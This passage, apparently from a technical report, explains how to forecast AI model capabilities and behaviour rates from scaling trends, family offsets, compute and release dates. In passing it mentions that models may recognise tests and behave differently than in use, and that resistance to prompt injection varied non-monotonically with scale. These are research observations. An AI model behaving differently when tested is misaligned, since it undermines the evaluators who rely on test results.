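The analyst can allow for differences in post-training by giving each family its own offset in the forecast. In the invented example, families A and B both followed the trend logit(p) = −4 + 0.1 × score. If a family C has post-training that lowers the logit by 2 at every score, its offset from that trend is −2.

| Score of C | Rate predicted by the trend | Actual rate in C |
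|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 2% |
| 30 | 27% | 5% |
| 40 | 50% | 12% |

At a score of 30, the trend gives a logit of −1, or 27%. C's logit is −3, or 5%. The repaired formula is

logit(p) = α + β × score + δ_f

where δ_f is the offset of family f. For C, δ is −2. The analyst can estimate it from one C model by subtracting the trend's logit from the model's. If the C model with a score of 20 shows the behaviour 1.8% of the time, its logit is −4, the trend's is −2, and the offset is −2. For a C model with a score of 40, the forecast is then 12% instead of 50%.

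Cai's team used the same kind of family term for abilities. For a disposition, the term has to come from a model with the same post-training as the target, so a pretrained model from the same family can't supply it. The test scenarios also have to be the same. If models can recognise tests, as the work on evaluation awareness suggests, the term describes how the family behaves in tests, which may differ from how it behaves in use.

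Measuring rare behaviours precisely takes many trials. With 200 trials, the C model with a score of 20 would show the behaviour about four times, and the standard error of its logit would be about 0.53. The forecast for a score of 40 would have a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 28%, even if the trend were known exactly. With 2,000 trials, the interval would shrink to 9% to 16%.

Without any results from C, the forecast has to allow for the whole spread of family offsets, as in Cai's method. Suppose the offsets have a standard deviation of 1 logit. At a score of 30, the forecast for a new family would be 27%, with an interval of about 5% to 72%. With a few trials from C, one can combine them with the spread across families by pulling C's measured offset towards the average. For the C model tested 200 times, this gives an offset of about −1.6 instead of −2.

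An offset can also go out of date. Li and colleagues ran their benchmark on earlier models from nine product lines. Violations rose in four and fell in five. Only two changes were clearly larger than the noise, and both were increases. GPT went from 6.3% in version 5.1 to 21.2% in 5.5 (1.4 logits), and Grok went from 40.0% in 4.1 to 62.8% in 4.20 (0.9 logits). Greater capability, different post-training or both could explain these increases. An analyst who had measured OpenAI's offset only on GPT-5.1 could not have known whether it still held for GPT-5.5.

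Researchers may be able to estimate an offset from a different test of the same disposition that is easier to run. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested this for four dispositions: preferring red to blue, risk aversion, introversion, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. They wrote questions easy enough that ability wouldn't limit the answers, and pushed models from six families towards one extreme or the other. The dispositions they estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. Dispositions and capabilities together predicted success better than either alone.

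Their model multiplies two S-shaped curves, one rising and one falling, instead of using a straight line in logits, so success is most likely within a band. If the upper edge of the band goes to infinity, the formula becomes the ordinary curve for an ability. This shape suits forecasts of task success when too much of a disposition, as well as too little, would cause failure. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) proposes a general set of such scales to make results from different tests comparable. Models that developers have shaped in the ordinary way may be harder to predict than ones that experimenters have pushed to extremes.

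### When the slope differs too

A constant offset assumes that C's line is parallel to the common trend. If C has a different slope β_C and the analyst measures the offset at a score of x₀, the forecast at x will be wrong by

(β_C − β) × (x − x₀)

logits. The error is zero at the model used to measure the offset and grows with every point of score beyond it.

This could realistically happen if C's developer kept correcting each model, whatever its size, until it showed the behaviour 5% of the time. C's slope would then be 0, and its offset from the trend would be about −0.9 at a score of 20, −1.9 at 30 and −2.9 at 40. An analyst who measured the offset at 20 would forecast a rate of 28% at 40, and one who measured it at 30 would forecast 12.5%, but the actual rate would be 5%.

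Two C models are enough to estimate a separate slope in principle, but the estimate will be noisy. If the two models score 20 and 30 and each shows the behaviour in 5% of 200 trials, the 95% interval for C's slope would be about −0.09 to 0.09. That only just excludes the common slope of 0.1, and extending the line another 10 points would add nearly a full logit of uncertainty.

Li's size comparison of two model families shows this problem in practice. From the smaller to the larger model, the logit of the violation rate rose by 0.3 in gpt-oss and fell by 0.7 in Qwen3.6. No shared slope can fit both, whatever offsets the analyst adds, although noise could explain the rise in gpt-oss.

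An analyst can check for this by leaving out each family's largest model, estimating the offset from the smaller ones, and comparing the resulting forecast with both the common trend without an offset and the smaller model's rate carried over unchanged. In Li's data, carrying over the rate would have missed by 7 points for gpt-oss and 15 for Qwen3.6. The slope of a fit against a capability score is worth using for that disposition only if the fit's errors are smaller than these.

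## Forecasting a model that has not been trained yet

A developer can plan a new model's compute, but nobody can measure its pretraining loss or capability score until later. To forecast behaviour from either one, an analyst must first forecast the loss or score, then read the behaviour off the fitted line at that value. Using compute avoids the first step, but models from different developers usually scatter more widely around a line fitted to compute than around one fitted to loss or capability score.

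### How the errors combine

Suppose the fitted line is logit(p) = α + βx. The forecast of x has a standard error σ_x, and models scatter around the line with a standard deviation of σ_r logits. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the predicted logit is

σ = √(β²σ_x² + σ_r²)

If the slope is 0.1 logits per point of capability score and the predicted logit is 0 (a rate of 50%), an error of 5 points in the forecast score moves the logit by 0.5, giving a band from 38% to 62%. If models also scatter around the line by 0.3 logits, the combined error is √(0.25 + 0.09) = 0.58 logits, and the band widens to 36% to 64%. Most of this error comes from forecasting the score. If the score were known, only the 0.3 logits of scatter would remain, and the band would be 43% to 57%.

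These bands cover one standard error either way, so about a third of outcomes should fall outside them. The 95% band is 24% to 76%, which rules out very little. For rarer behaviours the band is narrower in percentage points but wider as a ratio. With the same error, a forecast of 4.7% has a one-standard-error band of 2.7% to 8.2%.

The formula leaves out the errors in α and β, which also matter when the new model is far from those used in the fit. It also covers only one behaviour at a time. If an analyst forecasts twenty behaviours from one predicted score and the actual score turns out 5 points higher, all twenty forecasts will tend to be wrong together.

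### Forecasting the loss

A developer can forecast a new model's loss by first training several smaller models on the planned data with the planned recipe. The developer then fits the loss formula, also called a scaling law, to their losses and puts the new model's N and D into the formula. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2025) tested how well this works by collecting losses from 485 pretrained models, fitting more than 1,000 scaling laws, and predicting the loss of the largest model in each family from the smaller ones.

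The best error the scaling laws typically achieved was about 4% of the loss. Some of this error is unavoidable, because retraining the same model from a different random starting point can change its loss by up to about 4%. The laws still did much better than assuming the new model would only match the best smaller one, which was wrong by 18% on average.

A 4% error in the loss is large because loss changes slowly with scale. With Besiroglu's constants, the lowest loss for 8.4×10^22 FLOP is about 2.04, and ten times the compute lowers it to about 1.96. That drop of 0.075 is slightly less than 4% of the loss, so a 4% error in the loss is equivalent to about a tenfold error in compute. If a tenfold increase in compute raises the logit of some behaviour by 1, that error turns a forecast of 50% into a range of roughly 26% to 74%.

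Forecasts can be more accurate when the models share a consistent training recipe. For the OLMo family, Choshen and colleagues predicted the 7B model's loss to within 1% using only checkpoints of the 1B model and size constants taken from another study. The same method failed for OPT, where predictions for the 175B model were off by 37% when they started from the 8.7B model, 25% from the 13B and 15% from the 30B.

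Choshen and colleagues recommend fitting at least five models, because one unlucky run can distort the fitted scaling law. Several small models may be more useful than one large one. They also found that using checkpoints from throughout each run gave better fits than using final losses alone, provided the analyst drops the first 10 billion tokens. For families such as OPT and Pythia, dropping those tokens reduced errors from over 15% to between 4% and 10%. Once the real training run is about a third complete, its own checkpoints are usually enough to predict the final loss.

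#### How much tuning small models need

Forecasting the loss from very small models would take little compute. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, used models of 67 to 134 million for validation, and tested the prediction at 268 million. The result depended on how many hyperparameter configurations they tried at each size. (Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that a developer chooses before training.) With 4 configurations, they saw no law. With 16 they could not estimate it reliably, and with 64 the law was clear but extrapolated poorly. The extrapolation was accurate only with 256.

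A scaling law describes the best loss at each size, and a random search is less likely to get close to that loss when the model is small. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have a 28% chance of getting that close at 4 million parameters and a 73% chance at 134 million. With too few tries, the small models look worse than they should, which makes the curve too steep and the forecast loss of a larger model too low.

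Searching thoroughly at these sizes takes relatively little compute. If tokens grow in proportion to parameters, one run at 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million or 65,536 runs at 4 million. Running 256 configurations at each of 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters would use about a third as much compute as the 1-billion-parameter run.

The law can still be extrapolated only a limited distance. The 268-million-parameter test model was only eight times as large as the biggest model in the fit. When Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to independent samples of runs, the laws gave similar predictions near the data but diverged further out, because their estimates of the loss floor e varied widely.

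The assumed loss floor affected the comparison of two transformer designs. If each design had its own floor, placing the normalisation layers after each block's main computation eventually came out ahead in the extrapolation, but if both had the same floor, placing them before stayed ahead. A model with 100 billion parameters is about 3,000 times as large as the biggest one in the fit. Tiny models can help a developer choose between recipes, but they can't reliably forecast a leading model's loss.

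### Effective compute

Forecasting a capability score from compute has a different problem, which is that developers get more capability from the same compute every year. Effective compute corrects for this. It is the compute that an older, fixed recipe would have needed to reach the same capability. Ho and colleagues estimate it from

A = k ln C + b

where A is a model's capability in their original units, C is its training compute, k is the gain from more compute, and b is the quality of the recipe. A better recipe raises b. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for any given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

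Estimates of k within model families, where the recipe stays the same, averaged 0.168 across three generations of Llama. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of about 6 a year. A model trained a year later with five times the compute would then have about 30 times the effective compute.

The estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 1 to 50 times a year. Following the models with the best recipes instead of the most capable ones raised the central estimate to 9 times a year, with a range of 3 to 40. Most of the uncertainty comes from k. The effect on a forecast depends on how much compute the new model uses, as the table shows for a model trained one year after the current best.

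| Family that supplied k | k | Yearly rise in b | Capability gain, same compute | Gain, 5 times the compute | Gain, 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 1.13 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.95 |

The three sets of constants give nearly the same forecast for a model trained with five times the compute, which is about the yearly growth of the largest runs. They agree because all three have to reproduce the same past trend, so a lower k comes with a higher Δb. The forecasts differ noticeably only when compute grows by much more or less than usual. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, where one unit is about 24 points, they differ by about 3 points if compute stays the same and 5 or 6 if it rises a hundredfold.

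A yearly average also hides sudden jumps. An analyst who started from GPT-4.5 and assumed equal compute and average progress would have forecast a gain of 0.13 units for GPT-5, released about five months later. The actual gain was 0.56 units, about 10 points more on the index. The formula also assumes that recipes improve equally fast for small and large training runs, which Ho and colleagues had too little data to check.

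### The best performance a budget allows

The "prescriptive scaling" method of Zhang and colleagues estimates the accuracy that good post-training can reach from pretraining compute, without needing a capability score. It fits an S-shaped curve that is meant to lie above 98% of the models with a given amount of compute, so the fitting procedure penalises a model above the curve about 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it.

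At 10^24 FLOP, the estimated attainable accuracy is 83% on IFEval (following instructions), 56% on MMLU-Pro, 54% on MATH Level 5 and 42% on GPQA. These figures are useful for judging how strong a model with a given compute budget might be, but they are usually too high as forecasts for a particular model.

Zhang's team fitted the curves to models from one period and tested them on models from the next period, usually three months long. They tested only models within the compute range of the fit. The test therefore shows whether a curve holds over time, but not whether it holds at larger compute budgets, as a forecast for a leading model usually requires.

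The older curves counted as accurate on four of the six benchmarks because the share of later models below them was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the share can't exceed 100%, so a curve that was far too high would also be only 2 points off. The other measure, which does penalise such a curve, was about a fifth lower for the S-shaped curve than for a constant that ignored compute.

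The score a model of a given size can attain also changes over time. In a separate fit on model size and release date, the estimated attainable score of a 13-billion-parameter model on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% for the earliest models in the data to 94% for the latest. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a principal component analysis on their benchmarks. Three components explained about 95% of the variance, but only the first rose clearly with compute. Forecasts based on compute should therefore predict a model's general strength better than its particular strengths and weaknesses.

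### Release date as a stand-in predictor

Release date is the easiest predictor to obtain, because outsiders can usually guess it to within a few months. It is a proxy for everything that developers improve over time and has no effect of its own on behaviour, so a trend fitted to release dates works only while those improvements continue at the same pace.

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards, an acceleration of roughly 90%. An analyst who started from GPT-4 Turbo's score of 127.6 in April 2024 and added 8 points a year would have forecast a best score of about 145 for June 2026. Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 that month, 17.5 points higher. If the log-odds of a behaviour rise by 0.1 per point, a behaviour forecast at 50% would actually occur about 85% of the time.

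The evidence for a break is good, though no single test proves it. Ho and colleagues' detection method also found one in April 2024, but on simulated data without any acceleration it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. Other measures give better support. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, measures how long a task models can complete, which it calls their time horizon. According to Epoch AI, growth in the time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI also compared several curves by how well they predicted data left out of the fit, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures.

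The estimate of the earlier pace is less reliable. Epoch warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. The best score rose by only 1.4 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, so a forecast based only on those models would have missed by even more.

Epoch AI's comparison found that two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, described the trend best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. In Epoch AI's latest figures, from 2026, the best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. A date forecast therefore has to specify which kind of model it is for.

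The forecast also has to specify which product it covers. The trend describes the best model at each date, and most releases are below it. Grok 4.3 Beta, released on 17 April 2026, scores 149.2, and GPT-5.5 Pro, released six days later, scores 161.7. GPT-5.5 Instant, which the same developer released within the next two weeks, scores only 143.6.

Fitting the trend within one product line helps forecasts. A line through GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 predicts 161.3 at the release date of GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 161.1. A line through Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.8 predicts 160.1 for Claude Opus 5, which scored 161.6. These are only two forecasts, both less than three months ahead, and the scores have 90% intervals of about 3 points either way.

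Forecast errors grow the further ahead the forecast is. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* (2025) gave a slope of 15.5 points a year with a 90% interval of 13 to 18. Two years ahead, uncertainty in the slope alone gives a 90% interval of 5 points either side of the forecast, or a standard error of about 3. If individual models also typically differ from the trend by 4 points, the total standard error is √(9 + 16) = 5 points, the figure in the worked example.

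Epoch's re-estimates of the index add a smaller error. Between two editions, Llama 3-70B went from 119.1 to 122.6 and Gemini 3 Pro from 154.0 to 153.1.

None of these intervals account for another change in the pace of progress. The website Globaia reports that METR, in an assessment dated 5 November 2026, estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled. METR reportedly added that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. If the estimate is right and other developers speed up similarly, trends fitted by date to the 2024–2026 models will also predict too little progress.

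#### A complete two-step forecast

Ho and colleagues used their capability trend to forecast the time horizon of the best models in October 2028. They estimated that capability rises by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67, and extended the trend by three years to about 4.4 units. They then converted capability into a time horizon with a line fitted to existing models:

ln(time horizon in minutes) = 3.69A − 4.58

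Their forecast was 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

The interval seems to include only the error in the pace of progress. Over three years, the difference between 0.45 and 0.67 units a year comes to 0.66 units, which converts to a factor of e^(3.69 × 0.66), or about 11. The ends of the published interval also differ by a factor of about 11. The real uncertainty is larger, because the interval leaves out the scatter of models around the conversion line, which explained 85% of the variance, and the possibility of another change of pace.

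### When one step on compute is better

If an analyst forecasts the capability score from compute alone, the extra step gains nothing in principle. Putting A = k ln C + b into logit(p) = α + βA gives

logit(p) = (α + βb) + βk ln C

which is just a straight line in log compute. Fitting that line directly to the same models would give the same forecast with the same error. Two steps can be more accurate only if they use information that the compute fit lacks, such as the scores of a developer's earlier models, the recent pace of progress or results from a partly trained model. They can also help if many more models have a score than have a known compute figure, because the analyst can then estimate β more precisely.

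When the score forecast does use other information, the analyst can compare the two methods by their errors. Let σ_C be the scatter of models around the compute fit, in logits. Two steps are better if √(β²σ_x² + σ_r²) is less than σ_C. With a slope of 0.1 per point and a scatter of 0.3 logits around the score fit, the largest score error for which two steps still win is:

| Scatter around the compute fit (logits) | Largest score error for which two steps win (points) |
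|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 2.6 |
| 0.58 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 7.4 |
| 1.0 | 9.5 |

Within a single model family, forecasting directly from compute can be more accurate than forecasting in two steps. The line fitted to the three smaller Gemma 3 models missed the 27B model by 0.06, 0.33 and 0.21 logits on MATH, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. All three errors are smaller than the 0.58-logit error of a two-step forecast whose score forecast is off by 5 points. The scatter between developers can be much larger. Llama 3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B used nearly the same compute but are 1.6 logits apart on MATH Level 5. That pair is an extreme case, but even if the typical scatter is only 1 logit, a two-step forecast is better unless its score forecast is off by more than 9.5 points.

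A developer forecasting the next size of a model with an unchanged recipe should usually fit the trend against compute. An outsider rarely knows the compute planned for another company's model and is better off forecasting its score from that company's earlier releases.

A better score forecast may do little to improve forecasts of dispositions. If models from different developers differ by about 1 logit at the same score, a score error of 5 points raises the total error only from 1 to 1.12 logits. Measuring the family offset would probably reduce the error more.

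## Finding where a fitted trend stops applying

Two limits restrict how far an analyst can extend a fitted trend. The first is the range of the fit, which is visible on the horizontal axis. A forecast beyond that range depends on the assumed shape of the curve. The second comes from hidden constants, which are features that all the fitted models share. If the models all came from one developer and went through the same post-training, the fit contains no information about what happens when either of these changes, and nothing on the plot shows this limit.

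### Inside the range on one axis, outside it on another

Whether a model is inside the range of the fitted data depends on the predictor. In the invented example of families A and B, the behaviour followed logit(p) = −4 + 0.1 × score, and the analyst had data only from family A. B's largest model shows the behaviour 50% of the time.

| Predictor | Range covered by family A | B's largest model | Position | Forecast |
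|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Inside the range | 27% |
| Capability score | 10 to 30 | 40 | 10 points beyond it | 50% |

An analyst who checked only the fitted range would have trusted the wrong forecast and doubted the right one. The compute fit failed because all the A models came from the same recipe, so the fit did not show that the height of the line depended on how much capability that recipe produces per operation. B's recipe produces 10 points more from the same compute.

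A model can also be outside A's range in compute but inside it in score. Suppose a third developer wastes much of a 10^26 FLOP run, which is ten times more compute than any A model used, and gets a model with a score of 25. The compute fit predicts a rate of 50% for this model and the score fit predicts 18%. GPT-5, compared with GPT-4.5, is a real case similar to B's largest model.

How far a target lies beyond the fitted range also depends on the axis. The fit to the three smaller Gemma 3 models covered 1 to 12 billion parameters, and the target had 27 billion. On a logarithmic axis, that is beyond the range by 33% of its width. On training compute, the target was 23% beyond. The loss formula with Besiroglu's constants would give the four models losses of about 2.24, 2.09, 2.00 and 1.96, which puts the target 16% beyond the range. These losses are only an illustration, since Google's data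 and tokenizer differ. If the fit used the logarithm of the loss above its floor, the figure would be 29%. An analyst should therefore report the distance on the scale that the fit uses.

### What each predictor leaves out

The table lists both limits for the four usual predictors, with the first sign that the fit is failing.

| Predictor | Range limit | Hidden constants | First sign of failure |
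|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Largest model in the fit | Training recipe, tokens per parameter, architecture | Models of equal size but different token counts or ages separate |
| Training compute | Largest training run in the fit | Data, algorithms, amount and kind of post-training | Newer models are above the line at the same compute |
| Pretraining loss | Lowest loss in the fit, on one chosen text | Pretraining corpus, post-training | Models with equal loss but different corpora separate |
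| Capability score | Highest score in the fit, or the level where the benchmarks saturate | Benchmark set, ability profile, post-training | Errors cluster by developer, or change when the analyst drops one benchmark |

All four signs appear in the residuals, the differences between the measured and fitted logits. The analyst can sort these by release date, developer, tokens per parameter and reasoning setting. If one group is mostly above the line and another mostly below, the fit has left out something that matters. But a factor that was the same in all the fitted models won't show up in the residuals, so to find it the analyst has to compare the descriptions of those models with what the developer has said about the new one.

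#### Tokens per parameter

Developers often train every model in a family with about the same number of tokens per parameter. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) show in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* that this makes it very hard to estimate the separate effects of model size and amount of training data.

Suppose a model with N parameters, trained on D tokens, has a loss above the floor of A/√N + B/√D, and every model in the fit has 25 tokens per parameter. Then √D is 5√N, and the loss above the floor is (A + B/5)/√N. The data can determine only the sum A + B/5. If that sum is 5, A = 4 with B = 5 fits as well as A = 1 with B = 20. For a new model with 100 tokens per parameter, the first pair gives 4.5/√N and the second gives 3/√N. The same data are therefore consistent with the extra tokens cutting the loss above the floor by 10% or by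 40%.

In real fits the two exponents differ slightly, so the data contain only a little information about the split. Kricheli's team trained about 1,900 models of 5 to 77 million parameters to measure the effect. One set used 12 fixed ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The other combined ten model sizes with 12 token counts in a grid, so the ratio varied freely. The fixed-ratio fits matched their own training runs better, with an average R² of 0.985 against 0.953 for the grid fits. On models left out of both fits, the grid fits did better, with 0.932 against 0.837.

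The grid also won 97.3% of 1,500 paired comparisons, but this figure overstates the certainty because the comparisons refitted the same trained models and so don't reflect variation between training runs. When Kricheli and colleagues compared equal-sized subsets of public training runs, most of them larger, the grid designs won only about half the time at their usual threshold. The algebra holds at any size, but it isn't clear how much the problem matters for large models.

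Fitting behaviour against parameter count raises a simpler version of the same problem. The line describes models with the usual ratio of training tokens to parameters, and the data can't show how a different ratio would affect behaviour. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) gives the same warning about comparing model families by compute.

#### Architecture and training method

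A change of method can greatly reduce the model size at which an effect first appears. Wei, Tay and colleagues give the example of instruction tuning, which means fine-tuning a model to follow written instructions. The first study found that it lowered performance in models of 8 billion parameters or fewer and raised it only at 68 billion. Shortly afterwards, another team got a similar benefit at 11 billion parameters with an encoder–decoder model, which uses separate networks to read the input and write the output. Any fit that treated 68 billion as the threshold therefore assumed, without stating it, that the architecture would stay the same.

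Loss has similar problems. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that most of the training settings they varied barely changed the fitted line relating ordinary loss to benchmark loss, but all of those settings were conventional. They cite other work in which making a model deeper in stages during training markedly changed how loss translated into accuracy. Their results therefore justify assuming that the settings they varied are harmless, but not that every future change to training will be.

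Ruan and colleagues left instruction-tuned models out of their main analysis of capability scores to avoid the complications that tuning adds, so a trend fitted to that data has the unstated condition that the models had no post-training. They got similar results when they analysed instruction-tuned models separately, but most forecasts are about models with much heavier post-training.

### A trend that bends when nothing has changed

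A trend can also bend because the behaviour has two causes that grow at different rates. Suppose that the work needed to correct some behaviour in a model of size N is

B(N) = N^0.5 + 0.01 × N^1.5

The first term could be a common failure that grows slowly with size, and the second a rare one that grows quickly. On a log–log plot the slope at any point, called the local exponent, is the average of 0.5 and 1.5, weighted by how much of the total each term makes up:

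local exponent = (0.5 + 0.015N)/(1 + 0.01N)

| N | First term | Second term | Total | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,100 | 1.49 |

The faster-growing of the two terms is almost invisible at N = 1, where it makes up 1% of the total. At N = 10,000 it makes up 99%, even though each term has followed the same rule throughout.

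An analyst who measured B at N = 1, 10 and 100 and fitted a single power law would get an exponent of 0.65 and an R² of 0.99. At N = 1,000, the fit predicts 82 but the true value is 348, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 4. At N = 10,000, it predicts 364 but the true value is 10,100, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 28.

Canale proves in general that if a quantity is a sum of power laws with positive coefficients, its local exponent never falls as N grows, and it rises faster the more the exponents differ. A single power law fitted to small models therefore underestimates the quantity for every larger model. If some of the terms level off or disappear at large sizes, the result no longer holds and the fit may be too high instead.

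The test used to count failures can also miss some of their growth. Canale simulates a model with four kinds of failure, one of which grows fastest and never shows up in testing. A fit to the visible failures in small models gives an exponent of 0.91, while the exponent for all failures eventually approaches 1.30. Fitting only small models accounts for 0.24 of the 0.39 gap, and the hidden failures account for the other 0.15. Canale chose these exponents for illustration, so the simulation shows how the error arises but not how large it is in practice.

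The slopes between neighbouring sizes give the best warning that a fitted trend may stop applying. In the example, the slope is 0.54 between N = 1 and 10 and 0.76 between 10 and 100, which suggests that the single exponent of 0.65 is too low for larger models. Canale recommends reporting the slope between the largest sizes alongside the overall fit. Even extrapolating from that slope gives only 115 at N = 1,000, a third of the true value. Falling slopes suggest saturation, and a change of sign suggests that the trend reverses.

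Noise can easily hide such a bend. In the example, the middle point is 16% below the fitted line and the two end points are 9% above it, so measurement errors of that size would hide the bend. Canale calculates that, with five sizes spread over a factor of 100, the burden at each size must be measured to within about 11% to estimate an exponent to within 0.1.

The same formula can produce a reversal. If the budget for corrections grows in proportion to N, the share of it that they use is

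B(N)/N = N^(−0.5) + 0.01 × N^0.5

This share falls from 1.01 at N = 1 to 0.20 at N = 100, then returns to 1.01 at N = 10,000. An analyst whose largest model was at N = 100, where the trend reverses, would see a fivefold improvement and might conclude that larger models are easier to correct.

### Inverse and U-shaped scaling

Some real behaviours reverse in this way. In 2022 and early 2023, McKenzie, Lyzhov and others ran the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse. They received 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11. They tested entries on models trained with 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP, including private models from Anthropic and DeepMind that contestants couldn't use to select their examples. Performance on most of the winning tasks got worse with scale in most of the model series.

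McKenzie's team grouped the 11 tasks by likely cause. In some, a model would fail if it relied on memorised text, for example when asked to end a famous quotation with a different word. Others contained an easier task that a model could mistake for the real one. One of these added "not" to ordinary exam questions, so a model that overlooked the word would choose the wrong answer. In a third group, the worked examples in the prompt were correct but suggested a false rule. The last cause, imitating common reasoning errors in the training text, accounted for one task.

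An analyst fitting these results in 2022 would probably have forecast further decline. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, then tested the same 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and took about 2.5×10^24 FLOP to train, roughly five times the compute of any model in the contest. Performance still fell steadily with scale on only four tasks. On six it fell and then rose, and on one it improved throughout.

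*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* suggests, without testing it, that accuracy can fall and then rise with model size when a task contains a distractor, an easier task that leads to the wrong answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three models take a two-choice test. The small model can do neither task and guesses, so it scores 50%. The medium model does the distractor task on 60% of questions and guesses on the rest, so it scores 20%. The large model does the real task on 70% of questions and the distractor task on 30%, so it scores 70%. If the models are evenly spaced on the horizontal axis, a line through the logits of the first two scores predicts 6% for the large model.

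The recovery was often partial, and on several tasks the largest PaLM model still did no better than the smallest. McKenzie and colleagues added the PaLM results to their own paper, along with some for GPT-4, which improved on some of the tasks but did poorly on the one with altered quotations. They also found that resistance to prompt injection, in which the input contains a command to ignore the model's instructions, first improved with scale and then got worse.

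Trends can also differ between model families. One contest task gives several examples that share one answer, then an example with a different answer, and then asks a simple algebra question. As scale increased, performance fell for GPT-3, Gopher and Anthropic's models, rose for PaLM, and mostly fell and then rose for Meta's OPT. A trend fitted only to GPT-3 would have pointed in the wrong direction for PaLM, even at a scale where GPT-3 models existed.

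The wording of the prompt was another hidden constant. Performance on four tasks had kept getting worse, but when Wei, Kim and colleagues put one worked example before each question, three of those trends became U-shaped and one became flat. They also found that worked examples that spelled out the reasoning turned several U-shaped trends into steady improvement. So the point where a trend measured with one prompt stops applying may depend more on the prompt than on the models.

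On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, larger GPT-3 models were less truthful. Its creators had selected the questions to be hard for GPT-3, which probably strengthened that result. Wei, Tay and colleagues report that on a multiple-choice version, Gopher's smaller models did no better than chance, but the 280-billion-parameter model scored more than 20% above it. Ren's team found in its work on safety benchmarks that by 2024, more capable chat models tended to score higher. Those models had also gone through much more post-training, so scale alone doesn't explain the change.

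#### Later results

Studies from 2025 and 2026 still find cases where larger models do worse, but the evidence is weaker than in the original contest. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 problems in standard benchmarks on which larger models do worse. Their share ranges from 3.9% in the science and mathematics part of MMLU to 11.3% in BoolQ. On these problems, Llama models of 2 to 13 billion parameters score 48–68% and those of 70 to 405 billion score 41–54%. The study attributes the effect to prompting rather than a fixed limit on ability. Because the study selected problems on which larger models did worse, chance probably accounts for part of the gap, and the gap should be smaller on new problems.

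*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) compares pairs of vision-language models, which take images as well as text, within four families. It finds 13 kinds of question on which larger models did worse than smaller ones in at least three families, and 29 more on which they did worse in exactly two. Reasoning about several views of a scene was the only kind on which larger models did worse in all four families.

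Pairwise comparisons can show reversals even when there is no trend, as they did in Manek's Qwen 2.5 results. The vision results are less likely to be due to chance because they repeat across model families, but with many kinds of question, some would repeat by chance anyway.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) varies how long a model reasons instead of its size. When Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini reasoned for longer, their performance mostly stayed level or improved on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks, but fell on new tasks designed for the study. A trend can therefore reverse with reasoning length on different tasks from those where it reverses with training compute.

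### Breaks that a better predictor removes

Changing the predictor can make a trend easier to extend, but it depends on the kind of break.

Jumps are the easiest to remove because many are steep curves with too few models on them. Suppose the logit of success on some task rises by 4 for every tenfold increase in compute, and success reaches 50% at 10^23 FLOP. A family with models at 10^21, 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would score about 0.03%, 2% and 98%, which looks like a jump. Ruan's team filled such gaps by putting models from many families on one capability axis, and several tasks with apparent jumps then followed smooth S-shaped curves. Some of the smoothing comes from having more models, and some from removing differences in how efficiently families use compute.

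A smoother measure of the behaviour can also help. Wei, Tay and colleagues examined six tasks with apparent jumps and found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models whose scores were still near chance. They add that this improvement doesn't show at what scale the score will start to rise. Using loss as the predictor doesn't remove this difficulty, because Du's team still found a threshold, at a loss of 2.2.

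Reversals are harder to remove because a new predictor must change the order of the models to do it. Otherwise it only stretches or compresses the axis, and a curve that falls and then rises will still do so. Wei, Kim and colleagues plotted PaLM's average score on ten of the contest tasks against both compute and parameter count, and the curve was U-shaped on both. A new predictor could remove a reversal that came from combining model families, for example because the largest models in the plot were older and had worse data. A reversal within one family whose capability rises steadily with size will remain on a capability axis.

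Better predictors also don't remove effects of post-training that they don't measure, which is why forecasts of dispositions often need a family offset.

#### When progress speeds up

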